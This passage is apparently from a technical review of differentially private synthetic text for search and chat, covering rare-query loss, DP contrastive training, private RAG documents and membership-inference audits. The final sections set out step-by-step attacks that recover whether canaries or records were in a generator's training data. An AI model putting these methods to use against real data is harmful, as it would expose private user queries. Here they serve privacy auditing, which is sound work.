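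The noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale b = d/ε, where d is the number of queries per user. The threshold is K = d · (1 − ln(2δ/d)/ε). With d = 20, ε = 2.3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, b is 8.7 and K is 140. This ε covers only the choice of queries, and publishing their counts uses more of the privacy budget.

Suppose a week's log contains the four queries below.

| Query | Times typed | Chance of publication |
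|---|---|---|
| How to tie a Windsor knot | 400 | Practically 100% |
| A local election result | 140 | 50% |
| Side effects of an uncommon drug | 60 | 1 in 20,000 |
| A person's own name and phone number | 1 | 1 in 18 million |

The method correctly suppresses the phone number, but it also suppresses the drug query that 60 people typed. The threshold has to be this high because one user could have typed the same query 20 times. If nobody else typed it, publishing it would expose that user, and δ limits the chance of that. Keeping only one query per user would lower the threshold to 5.7 but discard most of the log.

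Korolova and colleagues tried the method on a week of queries from a major search engine. With 21 queries per user, the method could publish only 0.1% of the distinct queries, but these made up 33% of all searches. It protects a user's whole contribution, a stronger privacy unit than the single query that Yu and colleagues protect.

A threshold without noise would not be enough to protect users' privacy. Götz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues (2009) point out in *Publishing Search Logs* that an attacker can open many accounts and type the same query from all of them. If the rule is to publish any query typed 140 times, an attacker who enters it 139 times can tell whether a real person typed it too. They also prove that under realistic conditions no method with δ = 0 can produce a useful log.

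Later releases have also left out rare queries. *ORCAS* (2020), a public set of 18 million clicked query–document pairs, contains only queries that many users had typed. Such data can show what is popular or how people misspell common words. But a search engine also has to answer queries that almost nobody has typed before, which requires more varied training examples.

### How a search model learns from pairs

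A modern search model turns each query and each document into an embedding and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It learns from pairs of a query and a document that answers it. In a batch of 32 pairs, training pulls each query towards its own document and pushes it away from the other 31. The loss for pair i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(qᵢ, dᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(qᵢ, dⱼ)) ],

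where sim is the similarity of two embeddings and the sum runs over all documents in the batch. Losses of this kind are called contrastive.

DP fine-tuning clips each example's gradient to a length C, so one example can change the batch's total by at most C. This limit doesn't hold for a contrastive loss, because each document also appears in the sums for all the other queries. Adding a query-document pair to a batch of B can change each of the B existing gradients by up to 2C, and it adds a new gradient of up to C. The total can therefore change by as much as (2B + 1)C (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*).

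For a batch of 32 pairs, the bound is 65C, while the 32 clipped gradients can add up to at most 32C. Noise proportional to the bound would obscure most of the batch's training signal. In ordinary DP fine-tuning, larger batches reduce the relative effect of the noise, but here the bound grows as fast as the batch. Larger batches also take much more memory, because each pair's calculation needs a copy of every other pair.

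### The test on Bing queries

Carranza, Kurakin and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Query Generation for Privacy-Preserving Deep Retrieval Systems*, avoided the problem by applying DP before training the search model. They fine-tuned a generator with DP to write a query from a document. The generator's loss treats each query-document pair separately, so clipping works as usual. They then generated a synthetic query for each original document and trained the search model on the new pairs without adding noise.

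The data were nearly 533,000 pairs from MS MARCO, a public collection based on Bing's search logs. The generators were versions of T5, a Google language model, with 60 million to 3 billion weights. Carranza and colleagues checked random samples of the real queries against T5's pretraining data and found fewer than 1.9% of them there. The matches were mostly generic search terms.

The table shows results on real test queries, using the generator with 220 million weights. NDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

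| What the search model trained on | NDCG@10 | Right document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Real queries, no DP | 0.253 | 41.0% |
| Synthetic queries, no DP | 0.259 | 41.9% |
| Synthetic queries, ε = 16 | 0.203 | 33.4% |
| Synthetic queries, ε = 8 | 0.191 | 32.0% |
| Synthetic queries, ε = 3 | 0.183 | 31.1% |
| Real queries, trained with DP, ε = 16 | 0.052 | 8.6% |
| Real queries, trained with DP, ε = 8 | 0.039 | 6.5% |
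| Real queries, trained with DP, ε = 3 | 0.023 | 3.9% |

Without DP, replacing the real queries with synthetic ones does not reduce search quality, so the whole loss comes from the privacy protection. Most of that loss occurs by ε = 16, a weak guarantee, and lowering ε to 3 reduces quality by only another 2.3 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

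One of the paper's examples suggests that DP can make synthetic queries too vague or too unrelated to their documents for a search model to learn much from them. The document is about the cast of a Mickey Mouse series, and the real query is about the characters in the show. The query generated without DP also mentions Mickey Mouse. With DP at ε = 8, the query is "what is in this series?", which would fit thousands of documents, and at ε = 3 it is about some kind of code.

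At ε = 3, increasing the generator from 220 million to 3 billion weights made its queries more realistic, raising the MAUVE score from 0.30 to 0.71, but did not improve the search results. The right document reached the top ten for 31% of queries at both sizes. Only the smallest generator, with fewer than 220 million weights, did clearly worse, at 23%.

The loss was much smaller on other collections. Carranza and colleagues tested the same search models on 11 public datasets, including scientific papers, financial questions and arguments. The average NDCG@10 was 0.381 after training on real queries and 0.367 after training on synthetic ones at ε = 16, a relative loss of about 4%, compared with 20% on the Bing queries. Models trained on synthetic queries therefore seem to learn general search skills well but miss much of what is particular to Bing's users.

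### Is direct DP training really so bad?

Synthetic queries beat direct DP training by a factor of four at ε = 16 and eight at ε = 3. Kurakin and colleagues explain that one would normally expect direct training to do better, because it has to protect people in only one model, whereas DP synthetic data has to protect them in any later use. A generator pretrained on vast amounts of public text can make up for this disadvantage, and in search, training the generator also avoids the contrastive loss.

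But the baseline was weak. Carranza and colleagues describe their own direct training as naive, and limited memory restricted it to batches of 32 pairs.

Better methods now exist. In one, Li, Gong and colleagues randomly divide a batch of 8,192 pairs into 512 groups of about 16, compare examples only within each group, and clip each group's gradient to a norm of at most C. Each pair affects only one group, so it can change the total gradient by at most 2C, while the total can still reach 512C. However, each example has far fewer others to contrast with.

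They tested this by matching photographs with written descriptions. On a dataset of pedestrians at ε = 10, the right description was among the first ten for 65.9% of photographs, compared with 18.5% for the best earlier DP method and 15.5% with no private training. They did not test text search, but a similar gain there would make direct DP training a strong alternative to synthetic queries.

### Only the query is private

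Carranza and colleagues protect the query in each query-document pair and assume the document is public, as articles, products, films and advertisements usually are. Their training set keeps the original documents and replaces only the queries with synthetic ones.

This leaves a gap if the list of documents comes from users' clicks. A page about a rare illness might be on the list only because one person opened it, and a synthetic query does not hide that. Korolova and colleagues add noise to the click counts as well. A company could close the gap by generating queries for every document in its public catalogue, whether or not anyone had clicked on it.

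The guarantee also covers only queries used for training. Hiding a query from the search service while the user is typing it requires other methods, such as the noisy query embeddings in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026).

To test for memorisation, Carranza and colleagues added canaries containing random ten-digit numbers to the training data. Without DP, the generator leaked 67% of the numbers that appeared ten times and all of those that appeared a hundred times. At ε = 16 it leaked none, and among 100 candidates the true number ranked 43rd on average after ten repetitions and 32nd after a hundred. Random guessing would give about 50th. According to the paper, however, the numbers were in the documents, which the generator takes as input and does not write. The test may therefore be weak evidence about whether secrets that users type into their queries would leak.

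### Do private queries beat public ones?

A company can also have a language model write queries from its documents without using any private data. *The Wisdom of Many Queries* (2026) generates up to 20 varied queries per document this way. The real MS MARCO queries are short and built around keywords, so user data could still add information about how people search. Carranza and colleagues did not compare against a public baseline of this kind, so we cannot tell from their results how much the private queries helped.

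Chakraborty and Gupta (2026), in *SYNAPSE*, made this comparison for a different kind of search, in which an AI agent has to choose the right tool for each request from thousands of software tools. Examples of earlier requests help it choose. In their system, several organisations jointly train a generator with DP to write requests from each tool's public documentation. They also release a noisy count of how often people used each tool, which determines how many synthetic requests that tool gets. The search index stores these requests next to the documentation.

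The main test had 2,159 tools, of which 1,602 had no recorded use. The table shows how often a correct tool was among the first five results at ε = 4 for two embedding models, Jina and Nomic.

| Added to the documentation | Used tools, Jina | Used tools, Nomic | Unused tools, Jina | Unused tools, Nomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.5% | 50.1% | 56.6% | 69.9% |
| Requests from a public model | 41.2% | 51.7% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
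| Noisy usage counts only | 53.1% | 66.0% | 44.0% | 59.8% |
| DP synthetic requests | 57.4% | 60.2% | 55.5% | 69.1% |
| Real requests | 58.9% | 57.9% | 60.7% | 75.5% |

For tools that people had used, the DP requests did about as well as real ones and clearly better than the public model's requests. Much of the benefit comes from knowing which tools are popular, since usage counts alone did nearly as well with Jina and better with Nomic. But ranking by popularity pushed unused tools down the list much more than the synthetic requests did. For unused tools, the public model's requests were the better choice, at least with Jina.

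These results are probably too favourable, because language models wrote the "real" requests, which should be easier for another language model to imitate than requests from people. On a second catalogue, the advantage over public requests shrank to 1.0 point with Jina, which could be chance, and to 4.1 points with Nomic.

### When the documents are private

In retrieval-augmented chat, a chatbot searches a collection of documents and uses what it finds to answer. The documents themselves may be sensitive, for instance when they contain doctors' replies to patients. Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, replaced the whole collection with synthetic documents. They grouped the real documents by shared keywords, chosen from noisy counts, and applied private prediction within each group.

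One test used invented diseases, so a chatbot could name the right one only by finding it in the documents. Three chatbots were right 85% to 87% of the time with the real documents and 61% to 67% of the time with synthetic ones at ε = 10. Accuracy was zero with text from ordinary private prediction or private evolution, because that text reflected the average of the collection and left out the names of the diseases.

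A search system can instead keep the real documents and add noise to every answer, but then each question uses up privacy budget. At ε = 10 per question, 1,000 questions add up to a total ε of roughly 10,000, and the answers were still no more accurate than with synthetic documents.

Results were again worst for rare subjects. With one of the chatbots, accuracy was 79% for diseases that appeared in more than 150 documents and below 1% for those in 30 or fewer. Mori and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since a system that reliably answered questions about a rare disease would reveal that someone in the collection had it.

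The method also considerably reduced the quality of film recommendations, which drew on documents describing other users' tastes. The chatbots named one of a user's ten favourite films 55% to 71% of the time with real profiles, 41% to 54% with synthetic profiles and 23% to 44% with no profiles. Synthetic profiles preserved between a third and just under half of the benefit of real profiles.

### Search compared with chat

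Win rates and search scores measure different things, but both can show how often real queries lead to a better result. In chat at ε = 5.98, the model trained on real queries won four more of every hundred direct comparisons than it lost. In search at ε = 8, a looser budget, training on real queries put the right document in the top ten for nine more of every hundred queries. Near ε = 3 the two figures are closer, at roughly eight for chat, based on the estimated win rate, and ten for search.

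A slight preference counts as a win in chat, but a search result counts as worse only if the document drops out of the top ten. The real difference is therefore probably larger than these figures show. Some of it may come from the generators, since Yu and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter model and resampled its output, and Carranza and colleagues did neither.

A chatbot can learn from a good answer even when the synthetic query is vague, but in search the document is fixed beforehand, and a vague query no longer matches it. Retrieval-augmented chat is more demanding still, because the synthetic documents have to contain the answer.

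## What does the noise remove from the text?

Rare subjects did worst in several of the search experiments. DP limits what any one query can add to the release, so some loss of text that few records contain is unavoidable, whether that text is a phone number or a question about an uncommon illness.

The limit loosens as more people ask about the same thing. Suppose a release would mention a certain illness with a probability of 1 in 10,000 if nobody had asked about it. If one person asked and ε is 1, DP caps the probability at about 2.7 in 10,000, leaving δ aside. Each further query multiplies the cap by 2.7, so eight queries allow up to 30%, and ten remove the limit entirely. At ε = 5.98, two queries remove it.

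DP therefore only requires losing subjects that appear in a handful of queries, but existing methods lose far more. In the news half of the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, models trained on DP synthetic text began to outperform untrained ones only on facts that about 600 articles supported. Generating synthetic text also loses some detail without DP. When a fact about an invented creature appeared in a single record, a model trained on the real text answered 5.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 2.1% for a model trained on synthetic text made without DP and 0.9% for an untrained model.

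### A subject with eight queries

Suppose 8 of the 180,000 real queries that Yu and colleagues used concern a rare kidney disease and form their own cluster. The noise added to each cluster's count has a standard deviation of 10, so the disease's noisy count will usually be between −12 and 28, and an empty cluster's between −20 and 20. The best rule for telling them apart is to treat a cluster as non-empty if its noisy count is above 4. This rule is wrong 34% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a subject with 80 queries, the corresponding rule is wrong about once in 30,000 cases.

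The selection step therefore omits the kidney disease about 21% of the time. On average it picks nine queries about the disease, but it also picks four from each empty cluster because negative counts become zero.

Reducing the noise on the counts to a standard deviation of 2.4 would help. The rule would then be wrong only 5% of the time, and the total ε would rise only from 5.98 to about 6.4. The harder problem is that the clusters come from the synthetic queries. If the generator produces no queries about the kidney disease, there is no cluster for it. The eight real queries are then counted toward the nearest cluster, perhaps general medical questions, and the selection adds eight more of those.

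### How many queries are rare

User queries are unusually varied. Bao and colleagues call a text infrequent if fewer than 100 texts in the collection are close to it in meaning, as measured by embeddings. By this standard, 70% of 1.5 million queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M are infrequent, compared with 20% of Yelp reviews. DP text is often tested on reviews, and those results may not predict well how it performs on queries.

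Many of the frequent chatbot queries are also probably near-copies of one another. The average distance from a frequent query to its nearest neighbour was 0.06, compared with 0.26 for Yelp reviews. Removing duplicates would make the share of infrequent queries even larger.

At ε = 4, 74% of the frequent queries had a reasonably close synthetic text, but only 22% of all queries did, which is about what one would expect if none of the infrequent queries had a close match. Without noise, the figures were 84% and 28%. Most of the gap between frequent queries and all queries arises because the method deliberately drops small groups, so other DP methods may cover more of the rare queries. However, most queries in the data have few close neighbours, whichever method is used.

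### Long and unusual queries

Some of the loss comes from clipping, which favours short queries because long ones tend to have larger gradients. Suppose a short query has a gradient of length 0.4 and a long one has a gradient of length 4. Without clipping, the long query has ten times as much influence on the model. A clipping length C of 0.5 reduces the long query's gradient to 0.5 and leaves the short one's at 0.4, while C = 0.01 reduces both to 0.01. Each token of the long query then has much less influence than a token of the short one.

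In an appendix, Yu and colleagues report that generators trained with a small C produced noticeably shorter queries. They compared four values of C using LLaMA 7B at ε = 5.94, without resampling.

| Clipping length C | MAUVE, embeddings | MAUVE, single words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.843 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.874 | 0.704 |
| 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.839 |
| 1.0 | 0.868 | 0.819 |
| No DP | 0.987 | 0.980 |

Raising C from 0.5 to 1.0 doubles the noise, which probably explains why the scores fall again. The researchers also tried averaging the loss over a query's tokens instead of summing it. In preliminary tests, this produced short queries whatever the value of C.

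Clipping may also remove unusual words. Liu and colleagues suggest that names and numbers produce large gradients because the model assigns them low probability, so clipping reduces the influence of texts that contain them more than that of ordinary prose. This is their hypothesis for why their synthetic texts kept the style of the originals but lost the facts. If it is right, a long query full of specific details loses influence because of both its length and its details.

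### Shorter and more repetitive text

Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, measured such changes directly. They fine-tuned five open models with 3.8 to 14 billion weights on verbal autopsies (interviews about how a person died), book summaries, and Reddit posts about mental health. They trained each model without DP and at ε = 10, 5 and 1.

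Without DP, the synthetic texts were about as long as the originals. The losses grew as ε fell. The table compares ε = 1 with no DP and gives the range over the three models the paper discusses in detail. The other two models showed the same trends.

| Change at ε = 1 | Verbal autopsies | Book summaries | Mental health posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | −48% to −83% | −52% to −68% | −43% to −57% |
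| Grammar score | −11% to −13% | −26% to −40% | −9% to −25% |
| Share of distinct word pairs | −10% to −15% | −23% to −29% | −14% to −25% |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on the text | −1% to −5% | −71% to −75% | Not tested |

The paper's abstract gives a larger loss of length, at least 77%, because it divides the difference by the shorter length. When the length falls from 145 tokens to 82, the difference of 63 tokens is 43% of the original length but 77% of the shorter one.

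The grammar score is one minus the number of errors per token, as counted by software. Real book summaries score only 0.26, which would mean about three errors in every four words. The software probably flags many things that are not errors, so the score is better for comparing texts than for judging any one of them. The loss of variety is probably larger than the table suggests. Short texts have less room for repetition, so they should contain a higher share of distinct word pairs, but the share fell.

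The two classification tasks show that such losses matter more when a classifier must rely on subtle cues than when it can rely on a repeated keyword. In the first task, the classifier had to name the cause of death from 44 options, and more than 95% of the interviews mention the cause outright. Its accuracy was 87% to 88% with synthetic text made without DP and 84% to 87% at ε = 1. In the second, the classifier had to pick a book's genre from 227 options, and the summaries almost never name it. Its accuracy fell from 31–40% without DP to 9–10% at ε = 1, compared with 47% when trained on the real summaries.

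These losses are probably larger than a careful company would see. Çano and Habernal trained with batches of 8 or 16 texts, while Yu and colleagues used 4,096. Small batches leave much more noise in each step. Çano and Habernal's collections were also small, with 6,000 to 14,194 training texts.

### Specialised subjects

A small collection has the same problem as a rare subject in a large one, because few records contain each pattern. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text*, Sun, Zahid and colleagues (2025) tested five specialised collections of 620 to 10,301 texts each. Researchers must apply for access to two of them, so those two are less likely to have been in the generator's pretraining data.

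The team generated synthetic versions with DP fine-tuning and with private evolution, trained several classifiers on each version, and tested the classifiers on real texts. The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and wrong labels. It also shows the score for giving every text the most common label.

| Collection | Commonest label | Real text | Fine-tuning, no DP | Fine-tuning, ε = 4 | Private evolution, ε = 4 |
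|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | 9.1 | 71.6 | 52.0 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 53.2 | 73.1 | 54.9 | 53.2 | 55.8 |
| Posts about drug side effects | 41.8 | 80.7 | 69.5 | 41.6 | 62.1 |
| Financial texts | 41.1 | 76.8 | 62.7 | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| Legal texts | 51.4 | 64.9 | 60.2 | 34.8 | 49.3 |

On three of the five collections, DP fine-tuning at ε = 4 was no better than always predicting the most common label. Lowering ε to 0.5 made little consistent difference, presumably because performance was already so low. Even without DP, synthetic text fell well short of real text in most cases, and on the discharge summaries, the smallest collection, it was hardly better than always predicting the most common label.

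Private evolution did much better on the posts about side effects, although its text resembled the real posts far less. Its MAUVE similarity score was 0.02, against 0.42 for DP fine-tuning. A similarity score therefore doesn't reliably show whether the useful content survived.

### How average scores can still be high

These losses seem hard to reconcile with the MAUVE scores of about 0.97 and the small drop in their chatbot's win rate that Yu and colleagues report. The results differ partly because Yu and colleagues had 180,000 queries and a large generator, and partly because of how such scores work.

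Suppose 1% of the real queries concern rare subjects, these queries have their own clusters in MAUVE's histogram, and the synthetic text contains none of them. If everything else matches perfectly and the scaling constant c is 5, a common setting, the MAUVE score falls from 1 to about 0.9985. The scores at Yu and colleagues' two privacy budgets differ by five times that amount.

The histogram has only 500 clusters, so rare subjects seldom have their own. A question about an uncommon drug falls into a broad cluster of medical questions, where a synthetic question about aspirin can take its place. The score can therefore stay high even when most queries have few close neighbours.

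Win rates aren't any more sensitive to a single rare subject. If 8 in 180,000 queries concern the kidney disease, a test with 800 random queries has only about a 1 in 28 chance of including one of them.

In *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to assign the ten most frequent diagnosis codes, out of more than 5,000, to hospital notes. With synthetic notes at ε = 8, the F1 score fell from 0.70 to 0.54 when common codes counted for more, and from 0.67 to 0.40 when every code counted equally. The larger drop under equal weighting means that scores must have fallen most for the less common codes, even though all ten were among the most frequent in the collection.

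The loss also depended on the number of codes. With only the top three, the score that counts every code equally fell from 0.90 to 0.85. A test with a few broad categories, which researchers have often used to evaluate DP text, would have shown little loss.

### Minority languages and small groups

There is little direct evidence on how the noise affects different groups of people. Ramesh and colleagues compared their classifiers' errors by patients' ethnicity and sex, and found that gaps between ethnic groups widened under DP. They had given the generator ethnicity and sex labels in the same proportions as in the real notes, so the wider gaps probably came from less accurate synthetic notes about smaller groups rather than from a shortage of them.

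Other measurements come from tables of personal data, where the effect depends on the method. In *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022), synthetic versions of an income dataset had a smaller share of minority records than the original, and the gap in error rates between groups nearly doubled on average. One method, MST, left the share almost unchanged, did not worsen fairness and lost almost no accuracy. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) reports that one DP generator made large and small subgroups more equal in size, while another made them less equal.

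So noise can enlarge a small group as well as shrink it. In the kidney disease example, the selection picks slightly more queries on average than the real number. A group's share can be correct even if the text is poor.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well DP synthetic queries preserve different languages and dialects. Yu and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both kept only English queries. A minority language would probably lose more than a widely used one, though this is untested. It has fewer queries, the pretrained generator usually models it less well, and models tend to split its words into more tokens, which would make its gradients larger and expose them to more clipping. The same untested reasoning applies to dialects. The generator may also replace a dialect with standard wording, since the two share most of their vocabulary.

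### What helps

Resampling corrects the proportions of subjects the generator already writes about, but it cannot add missing ones. A larger generator brings the text as a whole closer to the real queries, though Yu and colleagues did not report whether this held for rare subjects.

In private prediction, batches that mix texts on different subjects blur those subjects together. Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues therefore put similar texts in the same batch in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025). In a test without privacy protection, using Yelp reviews, this raised the MAUVE score from 0.46 to 0.65.

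Finding the groups privately was harder. On a set of news articles, a DP clustering program found nine groups instead of the intended 500. The researchers then took 500 group centres from public encyclopedia text, which uses none of the privacy budget, but only 140 of the resulting groups contained at least 100 articles. They therefore kept the 100 centres with the highest noisy counts and moved all other articles to the nearest of these. This made the batches more uniform but merged the smallest subjects into larger ones. Their method also replaces the average prediction with the median, which uses less of the privacy budget when the predictions agree. The median changes little when only a minority of the texts in a batch lead to different predictions, so it also favours what most texts have in common.

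Collecting more data is a more dependable remedy. The noise on a count does not grow with the collection, so with ten times as many queries, the eight about the kidney disease would become 80 and stand out clearly from the noise. But the company would have to collect and keep ten times as many private queries. If it can't, queries written by a public model can fill some of the gaps, as they did for unused tools in Chakraborty and Gupta's experiment.

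## What can be inferred about real queries from the synthetic text?

The noise that removes rare questions from synthetic text should also hide who asked them. Researchers test this with membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given text was in the real data. The attacker's chance of guessing correctly depends mainly on whether the company trained the generator with DP, and on whether the attacker has access to the generator or only to the released synthetic text.

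Most of these studies report an AUC, the area under the curve of true-positive against false-positive rates. It equals the chance that the attacker gives a higher score to a text that was in the data than to one that was not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Because the AUC is an average, an attack with a modest AUC may still identify a few texts with confidence, so many studies also report the share of real texts that the attacker finds at a false-positive rate of 1% or 5%.

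### Holding the generator or only its text

A generator can compute the probability of any text, even text it would never write. An attacker who has the generator can enter a query they suspect was in the training data and check whether its probability is higher than expected. Common phrases get a high probability anyway, so the attacker needs a good estimate of what to expect. Ponomareva and colleagues note that simple attacks based only on how well a model predicts a text often fail on large language models. A stronger attack called LiRA trains additional models to estimate the probability the text would normally get.

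Someone who sees only the release has to work from a sample of the generator's output. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of a 60-token query from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻³⁰. An attacker with the generator could see this enormous change. But the query would still have practically no chance of appearing in a release of a million synthetic queries, so an attacker with only the release would have to look for indirect traces, such as word combinations that have become slightly more common.

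The DP guarantee is the same whether an attacker sees only the synthetic text or also has the generator. Keeping the generator private adds protection beyond that guarantee, but the company loses the added protection if someone steals the generator.

### Traces in pairs of words

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between the two attackers for text made without DP. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. They prepared 1,000 canaries for each collection, planted about half of them 12 times each, and generated as many synthetic texts as there were real ones.

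Their best attack on the release works as follows:

1. Count how often each word follows each other word in the synthetic text.
2. Use these counts to compute a probability for the canary.
3. Compute the same probability from four other releases, two made with the canary in the training data and two without it.
4. Divide the first probability by the average of the other four. A high ratio suggests that the canary was in the data.

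The table shows the AUC for each attacker.

| Canaries | Reviews, generator | Reviews, release | News, generator | News, release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts from the same source | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Written by a model, ordinary label | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.996 | 0.65 |
| Written by a model, special label | 0.999 | 0.68 | 0.999 | 0.67 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly lower values for the release, 0.71 for reviews and 0.66 for news. Either way, the release leaks much less than the generator. A canary planted 16 times was about as easy to detect from the release as one planted once or twice was from the generator.

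The oddest canaries leave the least trace in the released text. Meeus and colleagues varied their canaries from ordinary sentences to nearly random tokens. Odder canaries were easier to detect for an attacker with access to the generator, because the model had to memorise them word for word. As the canaries became odder, attacks on the released text improved at first, then weakened until they were no better than guessing. When the generator writes a film review, it starts with words that are likely in film reviews, and these almost never lead to a string of random tokens, even one the model has memorised well.

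The researchers therefore designed canaries that begin like ordinary text and end with something odd. For film reviews, 50-word canaries whose first 30 words were ordinary gave an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for canaries that were equally odd overall but had no ordinary beginning. User queries often have this form. For example, a request for a letter to a landlord begins like thousands of others and may end with an address that appears nowhere else.

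The traces are too faint to find by looking for copied passages. On average, 29.6 of the word pairs in one of these canaries appeared somewhere in the release when the canary was in the training data, compared with 28.0 when it wasn't. Eight-word sequences from the canary hardly ever appeared in either case.

The attackers in these tests had advantages that an outsider would lack. Their reference models were trained on the same real data as the target, apart from the planted canaries. The canaries also appeared 12 or 16 times, whereas Yu and colleagues removed exact duplicates and many near-copies from their real queries before training.

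### A second model trained on the release

Counting word pairs misses traces that are spread more widely. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, trained a second language model on the release and attacked that model instead. If a canary slightly changed the vocabulary or topics of many synthetic texts, the second model can combine these changes and give the canary a higher probability.

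The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B, without DP, on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron. For each type of canary they prepared 6,000 examples, planted 3,000 of them ten times each and kept the other 3,000 out for comparison. They then generated 100,000 synthetic emails and trained a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B on them as the attack model. A canary's score is its log probability under the attack model minus its log probability under the original Gemma.

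Most of the canaries were emails that Gemma wrote at several temperatures. A temperature of 1 produces a plausible office email, while at 2 the text turns into nonsense after a few sentences. The table shows the share of planted canaries that each attack found from the release alone, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Canary | Copies | Word pairs | Attack model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Enron emails | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
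| Gemma, temperature 1 | 10 | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, temperature 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma, temperature 1 | 3 | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma, temperature 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

Guessing would find 1%, so the word-pair attack found almost nothing here. Unlike the version Meeus and colleagues used, it had no reference releases to compare with. The attack model found up to a third of the canaries planted ten times, but very few of those planted three times. Mitchell and colleagues did not report attacks on the release for canaries planted only once.

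An attacker with access to the generator did far better than one with only the synthetic text. With ten copies of each canary, that attacker could perfectly separate the strongest canaries from the ones left out. The researchers conclude that keeping the generator private gives significant protection in this setting. They tested only one size of release, and a larger one would probably give an attacker more information.

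When given the first 50 tokens of a canary, the attack model also got the last ten right, or nearly right, more often if the canary had been planted. This is a more serious leak than revealing membership, because the attacker learns words they did not already have.

The paper is unclear about what data the attack model was trained on. Its pseudocode includes the canaries, which would make the test meaningless. The main text describes training on the synthetic emails alone, and the weak results with three copies fit that description. The attack model started from the same pretrained model as the generator, and an outsider might not be able to identify or obtain that model.

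### What the DP appendix covers

All of these results are for text made without DP. Mitchell and colleagues include DP experiments in an appendix, but there they attack only the generator, not the synthetic text. They used a smaller Gemma model with 1 billion weights, planted each canary once, and set the noise level σ to 1/256. The weaker of Yu and colleagues' two settings was σ = 0.81, about 200 times as high.

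With so little noise, the formal guarantee is practically worthless. In Gaussian DP, which measures privacy loss with a single number μ, the guarantee is μ ≈ 13,000, or about 570 under a more realistic assumption about how often each email is used in training. By comparison, the generator that Yu and colleagues trained at ε = 5.94 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.16.

After about 1,350 training steps, even this tiny amount of noise reduced detection of most types of canary below the paper's threshold for concern, which is finding 75% of the planted canaries at a false-positive rate of 25%. Only some of the Gemma-written canaries stayed above it. But with the noise, the model needed twice as many steps to predict new emails as well as a model trained without it.

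### Attacks on text made with DP

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) attacked DP releases in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*. They used hospital discharge summaries, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legal documents, with 604 to 5,102 texts in each collection. They targeted real records that appeared only once.

The researchers tested three generators, all based on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The first uses DP fine-tuning, and the second uses private evolution. The third, EPSVec, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It measures how the model's internal activity differs between real texts and texts the model wrote, adds noise to that difference, and uses the noisy result to steer the model as it writes. They ran each generator without DP and at ε = 4, 2, 1 and 0.5.

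They produced 100 releases for every combination. For about half of them, the real data included one record from a group of unusual records, chosen mainly because their embeddings were far from the average. For the rest, it included none. The attacker computed 32 scores for each target, such as its word overlap with the release or its distance to the nearest synthetic text. The paper's main results use whichever score had the highest AUC.

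Fine-tuning without DP leaked a lot. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83 on three of the collections, and the attacker found 34% to 61% of the records at a false-positive rate of 5%. So a record can be detectable without having many copies, at least when the collection is small and training passes over it several times. Across all settings, giving the attacker similar real texts in addition to the release raised the best AUC by only 0.009 on average, and letting the attacker run the same generator did not raise it at all.

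With DP, leakage from the fine-tuned generator fell sharply, from an average AUC of 0.74 to 0.59 across all four collections. Sun and colleagues report an average drop from 0.80 to 0.59, but the 0.80 fits only the three collections with strong leakage.

They conclude that DP releases still leak at every privacy budget, and that DP protects unusual records less well than ordinary ones. Both claims depend on small differences from an AUC of 0.5.

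### How much of the remaining signal is chance

Choosing the best of 32 scores after seeing the results raises the AUC even if no score carries any information. The paper acknowledges this choice and calls its results a worst-case audit, but it does not estimate how much chance alone would raise the AUC.

By a rough estimate, chance could produce the reported average AUC of 0.59. With about 50 records that were in the data and 50 that were not, a score that cannot distinguish them has an average AUC of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.058. The researchers average over repeated draws of the absent records, which could lower the standard deviation to about 0.042. If the 32 scores were independent, the best would average 2.1 standard deviations above 0.5, or 0.59 to 0.62. But many of the scores measure nearly the same thing. If they are equivalent to only five independent scores, the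 best would average 0.55 to 0.57.

The paper's appendix contains a fairer test, which trains a classifier on some of the releases to combine the 32 scores and then evaluates it on others. The table compares the two results for the fine-tuned generator, averaged over the four collections and three attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

| Privacy budget | Best score, chosen in hindsight | Classifier tested on held-out records |
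|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ε = 4 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| ε = 2 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| ε = 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
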